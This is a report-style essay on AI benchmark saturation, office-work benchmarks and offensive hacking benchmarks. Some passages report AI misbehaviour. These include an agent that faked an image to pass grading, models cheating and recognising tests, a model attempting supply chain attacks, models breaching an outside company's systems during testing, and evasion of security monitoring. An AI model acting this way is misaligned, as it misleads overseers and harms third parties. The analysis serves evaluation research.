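Akhtar and colleagues compared the saturation index of 60 text benchmarks to find out which causes matter most across the field, which individual cases can't show. They collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers and kept those that had appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and usable leaderboards. They then added some widely cited tests and others that filled gaps, such as multilingual tests. They tested six hypotheses using each benchmark's properties, which a team of 23 researchers had recorded.

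| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | Higher rate for English, but those tests were 16 months older on average |
| Human-written tests last longer than synthetic ones | Several kinds of authorship | Less saturation in expert-curated tests of similar age; synthetic tests too new to judge |
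| Multiple-choice and similar formats saturate faster than open-ended answers | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | All 60 | More saturation with age; no significant effect of popularity after allowing for age |
| Tests built from templates saturate faster | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference |

Of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied, 29 were saturated. The rate was 42.9% for benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% for those more than 60 months old. They conclude that age and test size predict saturation best, and that keeping a test private doesn't protect it from saturation.

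The conclusion about private tests rests on four benchmarks. If two of them were saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate among private tests would run from about 7% to 93%. The study would probably look the same whether privacy halved the saturation rate or had no effect. Its result is a reason to doubt that secrecy is enough to prevent saturation, but it doesn't show that secrecy is useless.

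The age trend is also uncertain, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that it was not statistically significant. Even with 30 benchmarks each in the youngest and oldest groups, which is more than they could have had, the 11.6-point difference between them would have had a standard error of about 13 points. Age had a more consistent effect in a regression that considered all the properties together. That regression accounts for 88% of the variation in the index, but this figure comes from the same 60 benchmarks used to fit it, and there were many properties to choose from.

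Even if the trend is real, its cause is uncertain. An older test's questions have had more time to leak, and developers have had more time to tune models to them, but more capable models have also taken the test. Akhtar and colleagues favour repeated exposure as the explanation, while noting that their data can't identify the mechanism. Following the same benchmarks over time, with new questions added at each stage, would provide better evidence than comparing tests of different ages.

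Test size has a different problem, because it is used to calculate the index. The scores of 95% and 92% that gave an index of 0.86 on 400 questions would give 0.48 on 10,000. Larger tests would therefore tend to show lower saturation even if size had no effect on scores, so the study is not independent evidence that larger tests last longer.

The result for expert-curated tests is more promising because authorship isn't part of the formula. Experts can write questions that take models longer to master, and GPQA's long life is consistent with this. But tests with different kinds of authorship also differed significantly in age, and the largest models have since effectively saturated the second version of ARC-AGI, one of the study's two named examples of durability.

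The 40 benchmarks with known problems, including contamination and wrong answers, were saturated more often than the other 20. But they were also about 20 months older on average, and researchers have had longer to find their mistakes, so the difference may partly reflect age.

### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself and call it desirable when models have mastered a valid test. Evidence of mastery would have to include good coverage of the skill and scores that stay high on new questions of the same kind.

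Winograd schemas are an older test built from sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Replacing "big" with "small" changes what "it" refers to, so the reader needs some knowledge of trophies and suitcases. Burnham argues on Epoch AI's podcast that success on these tests was a meaningful sign that people would be able to talk to computers in ordinary language. His colleague Tom Adamczewski doubts that AI would have had much impact if progress had stopped there. A benchmark score can't settle their disagreement about how much the skill was worth.

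Burnham makes a similar argument about GPQA. A high score is evidence that a model can answer other self-contained, graduate-level science questions, but it does not show how much the model would help a working scientist. He would find a benchmark useful even if models scored 100% on the day it came out, because it would show that AI could already do those tasks.

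## What leads people to build new benchmarks

People build new benchmarks for at least three reasons: models already score near the maximum on the old test, they have a question they can't answer with any existing test, or they need evidence for a decision. People built the successive general tests from GLUE to GPQA mainly for the first reason.

A new question can require a new test even while the old ones still work. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) includes the question of whether a model can improve at a task through practice. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests this by having a model play a long, campaign-style board game repeatedly. By August 2026, models played fairly well from the start but improved little, if at all, with repetition. The answer matters for safety because pre-release tests would underestimate a model that could later get better at something dangerous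 with practice.

People also build benchmarks to inform decisions, such as who should have access to a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A developer making that choice needs to know how much the model could help an attacker. A saturated test can still be useful for this, because if all the best models score far above the level that would cause concern, the developer doesn't need the test to rank them.

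### Whether saturation explains the new subjects

A common explanation for the spread of tests into hacking, mathematics and export control is that older tests saturated. This explanation fits mathematics best. Reasoning models saturated several mathematics tests, so researchers wrote harder ones, including FrontierMath. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. But saturation is only part of the reason even in mathematics, because Epoch AI also collects unsolved problems to find out whether AI can come up with new ideas.

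Epoch AI says it wants to know when AI will be able to hack almost any vulnerable system, and some of developers' release decisions depend on the answer. Saturation in other fields doesn't explain the choice of hacking, since a researcher whose science test has saturated can write harder science questions. But the need for harder tests is now a reason to build new hacking benchmarks too, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test.

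Saturation explains export-control benchmarks least well. MMLU has included questions on professional law since 2020, but even a perfect score on them wouldn't show an exporter whether a model can find the right control code for a machine part. The demand for export-control tests comes from legal and administrative needs, and it would exist even if no general benchmark were saturated.

Saturation explains why researchers replace a test within a subject much better than it explains how they choose a new subject. Saturation and the spread of tests to new subjects probably coincide because both result from better models. These models score near the maximum on old tests, and they are also capable enough that people worry about their hacking or consider using them for legal work.

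### The old recipe and the cost of changing it

According to Epoch AI, reasoning benchmarks have usually followed a recipe. The tasks are text only, an expert can do them within several hours, the answers are easy to grade, and human experts still outperform the models. In May 2026 Epoch AI called this recipe obsolete and advised designers to give up at least one of its four elements.

The easiest change is to test models on images instead of text. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked at which step each part first appeared. The best models scored around 40%, while informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. Epoch AI thinks one person can still make an interesting visual test in about a week. However, a test based on a single piece of furniture provides little evidence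 about visual reasoning in general, and Epoch AI noted that models were improving quickly in this area.

MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding test, replaces short tasks with long ones. Epoch AI developed it with METR, a research group that tests AI agents. They can make the test harder by choosing a bigger program, and the largest ones in the early experiments had roughly 100,000 lines of code. Models rebuilt one program of about 16,000 lines. Adamczewski, the main engineer on the project, guesses that this would take an unaided engineer several weeks, but nobody has timed a person doing it.

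MirrorCode is still easy to grade, because software can compare the rebuilt program's outputs with the original's, but it is expensive to build and run. Adamczewski thinks three engineers would have built it much faster. The longest runs he described used hundreds of millions of tokens, up to a billion. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a billion-token attempt at one program would cost at least $8,000 before discounts.

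OpenAI's GDPval covers self-contained tasks from a wide range of office work, which makes it hard to grade. The model receives instructions and supporting documents and returns a finished document, which human experts grade. Adamczewski guesses that GDPval cost OpenAI millions of dollars. OpenAI also built an automatic grader, but according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, it agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than they agree with each other.

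GDPval was expensive, but on Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham described it as already close to saturated. A variant called GDPval-AA uses an Elo rating, which comes from head-to-head comparisons and has no maximum. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5 on the second version of GDPval-AA. An Elo rating can keep separating models for longer than a score with a fixed maximum, provided the judge can still tell which of two good reports is better.

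People also build new benchmarks for tasks where human experts still outperform AI. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can carry out the later stages of another model's training. It has no answer key, and a system that beats the human result can keep improving. One drawback is the cost of computing, which Epoch AI says makes some realistic tests of AI research impractical. Another is that nobody knows the highest possible score. For benchmarks made of unsolved mathematics problems, Burnham says the hard part is thinking of interesting problems whose solutions a program can check.

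### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) shares only one of the four elements of older benchmarks, which is that human experts outperform AI. Its projects involve images, sound and video, they often take days, and only people can grade them reliably.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) with the data company Scale AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how they recruited 358 freelancers from Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They paid about $22,500 for 550 projects, an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240.

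Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One client wanted a new 3D model and renders of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, jobs that require conversation with a client, and jobs whose results take a long time to judge. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so a score on RLI doesn't apply to all remote work.

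A human evaluator compares the agent's files with the professional's and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had tried scoring with detailed checklists, but work could meet every requirement and still fall short of a professional standard.

In October 2025 the best agent on RLI, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5% (6 of 240 projects). United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.1% (5 projects) and GPT-5 at 1.7% (4 projects). RLI therefore left agents much room to improve but barely distinguished between them. Mazeika and colleagues partly solved this by also having evaluators compare agents' work in pairs, so that a near miss could rank above a very poor attempt.

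By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% (99 projects) for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The test now separates the leading models easily, but their order can change on other tests. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, another test of office work.

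Some of the rise came from better test conditions. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The spending limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. At that limit, one full run of Fable 5 could cost $36,000, more than the builders paid freelancers for all 550 samples.

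How long RLI will last depends on whether this pace continues. The best agent's odds of success grew 27-fold in a little over a year, from 1:39 to about 7:10. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the best agent will reach a 90% success rate around the end of summer 2027, less than two years after RLI came out. This is a rough projection from a few scores under changing conditions. It also assumes that 90% is attainable, although one competent freelancer might not match another's accepted work nine times out of ten.

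Even so, a two-year life would be no longer than GPQA's, and the test is far more expensive to run and grade. A benchmark that takes six months to build can also miss a quarter of a two-year window before anyone uses it. Burnham recommends publishing a few of the harder tasks before finishing the rest, to find out whether models can already do them.

Making tasks longer may not make a benchmark much harder for AI agents. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on RLI tasks that took professionals longer. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art or coding tasks that would take a person hours, but they couldn't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

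### Grading gets harder as the work improves

Early failures on RLI were easy to spot. Burnham recalls an RLI author describing an agent that was asked to draw the Superman logo and submitted an unrecognisable blob. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but agreement is easy when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. At an automation rate of 41%, many more projects are close to the borderline, and the original agreement figure is little guide to how consistently people judge those.

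An automatic judge would be cheaper than human judges, so the Center for AI Safety built one that opens the files in the relevant applications and inspects them. The center adjusted it to match the pass rate human judges gave four earlier systems, then tried it on two new models.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automatic judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

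The automatic judge put the models in roughly the right order but made both new ones look more than twice as capable as they were. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are poor at operating professional software. The automatic judge may still be good enough for finding out which model is better, but not for measuring how much work a model can take over.

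### An exam that kept the recipe

Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, kept most of the format of earlier benchmarks. Its expert-level questions are mostly text and have definite answers. In *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, Voss (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score without tools, 46.9%, and puts human experts more than 40 points higher.

*Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 took first place on the exam without tools when the model came out in June 2026, so 46.9% is no longer the best score. Still, a score of 46.9% from a 2026 model is evidence against Epoch AI's view that the recipe is obsolete. Sufficiently obscure or difficult questions kept this exam useful for more than a year without costly grading. How much headroom is left depends partly on how many of its official answers are correct.

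### Counting benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 developer reports from January 2022 to November 2025. This is the best available count of benchmarks in use, but it understates how many exist because it leaves out those that researchers published and no major developer adopted.

Their final sample of 60 tests reflects the requirement that a test appear in at least five reports, other filters, including one that removed tests with images, and the tests they added from elsewhere. The number that appeared in at least five reports could therefore be higher or lower than 60.

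Anyone making a newer count would also have to decide what counts as one benchmark. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page lists nine leaderboards for AI agents. Three of them belong to the SWE Atlas family, and two are the public and private versions of SWE-bench Pro. If each of these groups counts as one benchmark, Scale has six agent benchmarks instead of nine. A large part of the apparent growth in benchmarks could come from new versions and subdivisions like these, which add much less information than tests of new abilities.

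### Who builds benchmarks and who pays

AI developers build some of the best-known benchmarks themselves, as OpenAI did with GDPval. They have the money and staff to do this, but they also compete on the results. Other benchmarks come from companies such as Scale AI and Mercor, which sell human-made training data to AI developers. These companies have access to experts who can write difficult tasks, and their customers want to score well on those tasks.

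Mercor tested Claude Fable 5 on its own APEX-SWE coding benchmark before the model's launch. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives Fable 5 a score of 65.5%, compared with 45.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, each with a margin of error of about 6 points. The gap is too large to be chance. But Mercor has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because it benefits from publicity for its benchmark and from early access to new models. Burnham raises a subtler problem, which is that a developer might buy practice tasks that happen to resemble somebody's hidden benchmark, and neither side would necessarily know.

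The non-profit Epoch AI discloses that its work on combining benchmark scores received funding from Google DeepMind. DeepMind researchers took part in the work, and DeepMind's parent company sells some of the models being compared. Philanthropists have also paid for benchmarks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who supported a proposal for an Epoch AI benchmark on Manifund, *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*, wrote on the proposal's page that he wanted tests that would help forecast when AI could automate AI research. Donors with this aim are more likely to pay for tests of research ability than for tests of routine clerical work.

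Independent testers also depend on access to the models. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that US export controls interrupted the first RLI evaluation of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. The model had scored 16.1% by then, and would have scored 14.6% if it had failed the remaining 22. The interruption made little difference to the score, but it could have made a large one if the missing projects had all been of one type.

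Whoever funds a benchmark, its builders have a reason to choose tasks that current models fail. Adamczewski argues that a team with the only unsaturated benchmark would have something very valuable. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for tracking progress, but the resulting scores will understate how well models do on ordinary work.

Epoch AI has tried taking tasks from its own employees' regular work and judging the results by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. Epoch AI knows what good work looks like on these tasks, but the results apply most directly to employers with similar jobs and standards.

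## Benchmarks of offensive hacking skill

Finding a security flaw takes much the same skill whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had several frontier models look for weaknesses in its own cloud computing system. For under £150, one model found a five-step path that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' data. The institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. An attacker with the same model and access could have found the path too.

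Hacking skill also affects release decisions, as with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic held back an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026 because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. OpenAI sorts its models by whether they reach a level of cyber capability it calls "Critical". Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach that level.

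Governments want to know how long defenders have before an ability spreads. Developers of closed models can restrict access and add safeguards, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without safeguards. In a comparison by the AI Security Institute, the best open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.2, from June 2026. It did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, which suggests a lag of about four months on those tasks.

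### Capture-the-flag tasks

The least realistic tests are capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs. The organiser sets up a deliberately vulnerable system and hides a string of characters, the flag, inside it. Grading is easy because a program compares the string the model submits with the correct one. A long random string is practically impossible to guess, so the result leaves little room for dispute.

Cybench, from 2024, is a set of 40 such tasks taken from four human competitions. In *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the testing lab Irregular describes it as a commonly used industry benchmark. The best model in the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 40 (17.5%) without hints. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review for Epoch AI of the public evidence, Ho (2026) writes that Claude Mythos Preview had nearly saturated the test by spring 2026.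 The report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July lists five hacking tests, and Cybench isn't among them.

The AI Security Institute has its own suite of 95 short tasks in four difficulty tiers. No model could complete any expert-tier task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* later gave 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The two figures for Mythos Preview differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8-point gap between the models, so this suite can't rank them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, by February 2026 at the latest, the leading models were all getting full marks on the basic tasks.

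### Reproducing known flaws

CyberGym, from 2025, uses 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software instead of staged puzzles. The model receives the code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. A program then runs that input on the vulnerable and repaired versions. The attempt succeeds if only the vulnerable version fails.

When CyberGym came out, the best combination of model and scaffold reproduced 11.9% of the flaws. Anthropic later measured 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview, three models released within about six months of each other. With this many items, the standard error at 83% is 1 point, so sampling error can't explain the rise.

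Models may succeed partly because of contamination, since the flaws and their fixes are public. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that a model that remembers the fix still has to get the software running and reach the faulty code, so success is evidence of real skill. But it isn't evidence that the model could have found the flaw first.

Testing models on recent flaws keeps the answers out of their training data, but the models may still find answers published online. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which OpenAI's model had to run code outside a restricted environment. The software's developers had added a fix to their public code 55 minutes before the test began. GPT-5.6 Sol found the fix, worked out that the installed version was still vulnerable, and finished the task about four hours into the test. The fix reached ordinary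 users four days later. The published fix spoiled the item as a test of discovery, but the result is a serious warning about how quickly an attacker can use such a fix.

Some newer tests require the model to turn a flaw into a working attack, which can be a separate skill from finding the flaw. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at identifying vulnerabilities but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Later in 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on two such tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Both tests could still distinguish between those models, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench.

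### Attacks on a simulated network

A real intrusion usually takes many steps across several machines. A cyber range is a simulated network where testers can safely let a model attempt the whole sequence. The AI Security Institute's range The Last Ones imitates a small company network and has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely.

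In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

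Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and from about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. Taken alone, the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, but the first completions of Cooling Tower make that less likely.

The institute's next range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It had stronger security controls than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no planted weak path for the model to discover, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs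 that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Each range is in effect a single test item, even though the institute ran the test many times. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence that it can break into Zero Energy, since the lower end of a 95% interval for its success rate is about 74%. They are much weaker evidence that it can break into other networks, because repeated attacks on one network don't show how much results vary between networks.

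### Attacks on real products

Irregular released FrontierCyber in late June 2026 to combine real targets with repeatable conditions. Each challenge asks a model to attack a current product, such as a phone, a database or a network service, with its normal defences on where the test setting allows. The testers set the goal and the starting position but don't plant a flaw or suggest a route. The goal might be to read a protected file, gain more privileges than the starting account, or reach a restricted part of a network. Each challenge has a hidden flag that becomes visible only if the model achieves the goal, so a program can confirm success.

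Nobody knows in advance how hard such a challenge is, because nobody knows whether the software has an undiscovered flaw or where it might be. Irregular therefore estimates the difficulty from features such as the quality of the defences and how closely others have already examined the software, then revises the estimate after seeing how models do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates for two OpenAI models on the same 226 challenges.

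| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 15% (34) | 38% (86) |

The overall gap is more than five standard errors, so GPT-6 Astra is clearly better at these challenges. The difficulty labels are a poor guide to how hard the challenges are for these models. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on Easy challenges than in any other band except Elite. Chance could produce part of this pattern if the bands are small. Irregular advises reading results across the whole suite because any single prediction can be wrong.

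Products also change while the benchmark is in use. Companies repair flaws, and researchers publish the details of others, so a challenge can get harder or easier. Irregular therefore freezes the challenge set and software versions in a "snapshot", and it advises comparing models only on the same snapshot at the same time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) on an earlier set and 34 of 226 (15%) on the later one, though the model itself may not have changed.

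Models also get credit for partial progress. For example, a phone's web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so testers install an app with an unusual name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past a security boundary, even if it never reaches the goal. An expert then reviews the attempt. Partial credit makes the benchmark more informative when scores are near zero, but it requires human judgement, which checking for a hidden flag did not.

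Irregular carried out these assessments with OpenAI, so it has the same kind of conflict of interest as Mercor. However, the affected vendors can independently check its most important findings, because Irregular reports the flaws to them.

### What replaces the pass rate

When two models complete nearly every task, testers can still compare how much each spends. Suppose two models each succeed in 8 of 10 attempts on a range. Model A works quickly and stops early when it makes no progress, while model B tries many more things and reaches its spending limit when it fails.

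| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Cost of each successful attempt | $30 | $200 |
| Cost of each failed attempt | $50 | $600 |
| Total for 10 attempts | $340 | $2,800 |
| Cost per success | $42.50 | $350 |

The cost per success is total spending divided by the number of successes, so it includes spending on failed attempts. An attacker with $10,000 could expect about 235 successes with model A and 29 with model B, though the two models have the same pass rate.

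Both Astra models passed Zero Energy on every run that finished. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. On a defended network, the time matters as much as the money, because defenders would have had well under half as long to notice the newer model.

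Costs can fall because a model needs fewer tokens or because its developer cuts the price. To exclude price differences, Irregular assumed the same price per token for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and still found Astra's successes substantially cheaper. Xint, a company that sells AI security testing, tracked the cost of finding one critical flaw that wasn't in the models' training data. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that models couldn't find the flaw in May 2026, but found it for $43 in July and about $4 in September. This result covers only one flaw, chosen by a company that benefits from concern about cheap attacks.

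A long attack chain is useful when models fail before the end, because it shows how far they got. Opus 4.6 never completed *The Last Ones*, but its average of 16 steps out of 32 gives a fuller picture of its performance. The steps aren't equally hard, so this average doesn't mean it got halfway. A step count also depends on the token budget and means little without it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's study of seven models on its two early ranges, found that each tenfold increase in tokens brought roughly the same improvement, with no sign of levelling off.

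Another approach is to measure a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. The AI Security Institute estimates a "time horizon", the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later had horizons well above this trend.

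Time horizons can saturate as well. To find the length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, testers need tasks long enough for the model to fail. The institute's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a horizon. The institute has timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimates how long the rest would take them.

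The amount of human help needed is harder to measure. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, from the research institute RAND, describes a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools. The trial found limited evidence that the tools made people more successful. RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, which solved every capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that the only human help needed was dealing with stalled processes.

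RAND changed both the models and how it used them between the two experiments, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more. It does show a problem with measuring only how much AI helps people. The people in the trial may have limited what the AI could achieve, in which case a finding that it barely helped them would be weak evidence that an agent working without them is safe.

### The dispute over what the scores mean

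In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says that his company's agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By the last quarter of 2025, Armadin had concluded that the tests were "totally saturated". Slater thinks they cover only basic skills and are very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells simulated attacks by AI agents, so it gains customers if companies decide that public tests aren't enough.

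Slater's date is too early for ordinary frontier models. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reproduced only about half of the flaws in CyberGym, a public benchmark. His agents had extra training and help from human experts, so both results can be right, but they don't show that every public benchmark was useless at that time.

The AI Security Institute, which has no security product to sell, reached a similar view of simpler tests some months later. In April 2026 it wrote that environments without defences would stop distinguishing between the most capable models, and in May it said that some of the newest models were at the limit of what its short tasks could measure. The institute also cautions that its results on The Last Ones are limited because the range had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm.

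Tests have since moved closer to real conditions. During FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and a current phone. These results make it hard to maintain Slater's claim that testers measure only the basics. But Irregular had made the browser challenge easier by turning off a protection that would normally contain the damage, so the flaw wouldn't have been enough to take over an ordinary user's browser.

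Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that in Zero Energy, no security team was watching the network and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team is probably the bigger limitation. In a separate set of 22 short tasks, Irregular tests whether models can avoid detection by security and monitoring tools. GPT-5.5 scored 54% on the evasion tasks and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, although it averaged 100% on the network-attack and vulnerability tasks. The group is small, but the scores show no sign that models have improved at avoiding detection, the skill they would need most against an alert defender.

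Models' rankings can depend as much on their tools as on this choice of setting. Booz Allen, a US government contractor, scored 18 models on what they did in a live network. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, ahead of Grok-4.5 with 49, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the ranking no longer held when Booz Allen gave Sonnet 5 additional attack software. A low score with a basic scaffold is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to release.

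### Safeguards that lower the score

Refusals can greatly lower a score. A model that can solve 80% of the tasks but refuses a quarter of those scores 60%. Testers who want to know what a model can do usually ask its developer for a version without the hacking safeguards, as the AI Security Institute did for Zero Energy and Irregular did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much safeguards can lower a model's score. The two share the same underlying model, as the 5.2 versions do, but when Fable's safeguards detect a hacking task, they pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8. The Mythos result is the relevant one for someone worried that the model could be stolen or its safeguards bypassed, and the Fable result is closer to what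 an ordinary customer can get.

The practical difference between those two results depends on how well the safeguards work. When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension under export law, Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard benchmark for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The benchmark is meant to grade the harm a jailbreak makes possible instead of only recording that one exists.

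Even with the safeguards removed, a model may perform below its full ability. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, told Axios that models have begun to cheat more and to recognise when somebody is testing them. A score then depends on the model's tendency to behave in these ways as well as on its hacking skill.

### The rising cost of testing

More realistic tests are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, says a client asked him to make a popular hacking benchmark harder by using serious, unpublished software flaws. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, he puts the price of one such flaw at $50,000 to $100,000 and says he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a 40-item benchmark, the size of Cybench, would cost $2 million to $4 million. An item would also lose much of its value once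 the software's maker learned of the flaw and fixed it.

Running a test can be cheap compared with building it. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on the Zero Energy range would have used about $2,000 of computing, while the range took five months to prepare. Other evaluations use large amounts of computing, and Axios reports that some testers find them too expensive. Testers also told Axios that they sometimes get days with a new model instead of weeks, through a single shared connection with usage limits. Chan says these problems arise because developers give access voluntarily.

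Keeping models contained during these tests takes additional work. In July 2026, OpenAI models breached an outside company's systems during safety testing. Stricter isolation reduces this risk but can also cut the model off from the connected systems that would make the test realistic.

### The classified US tests

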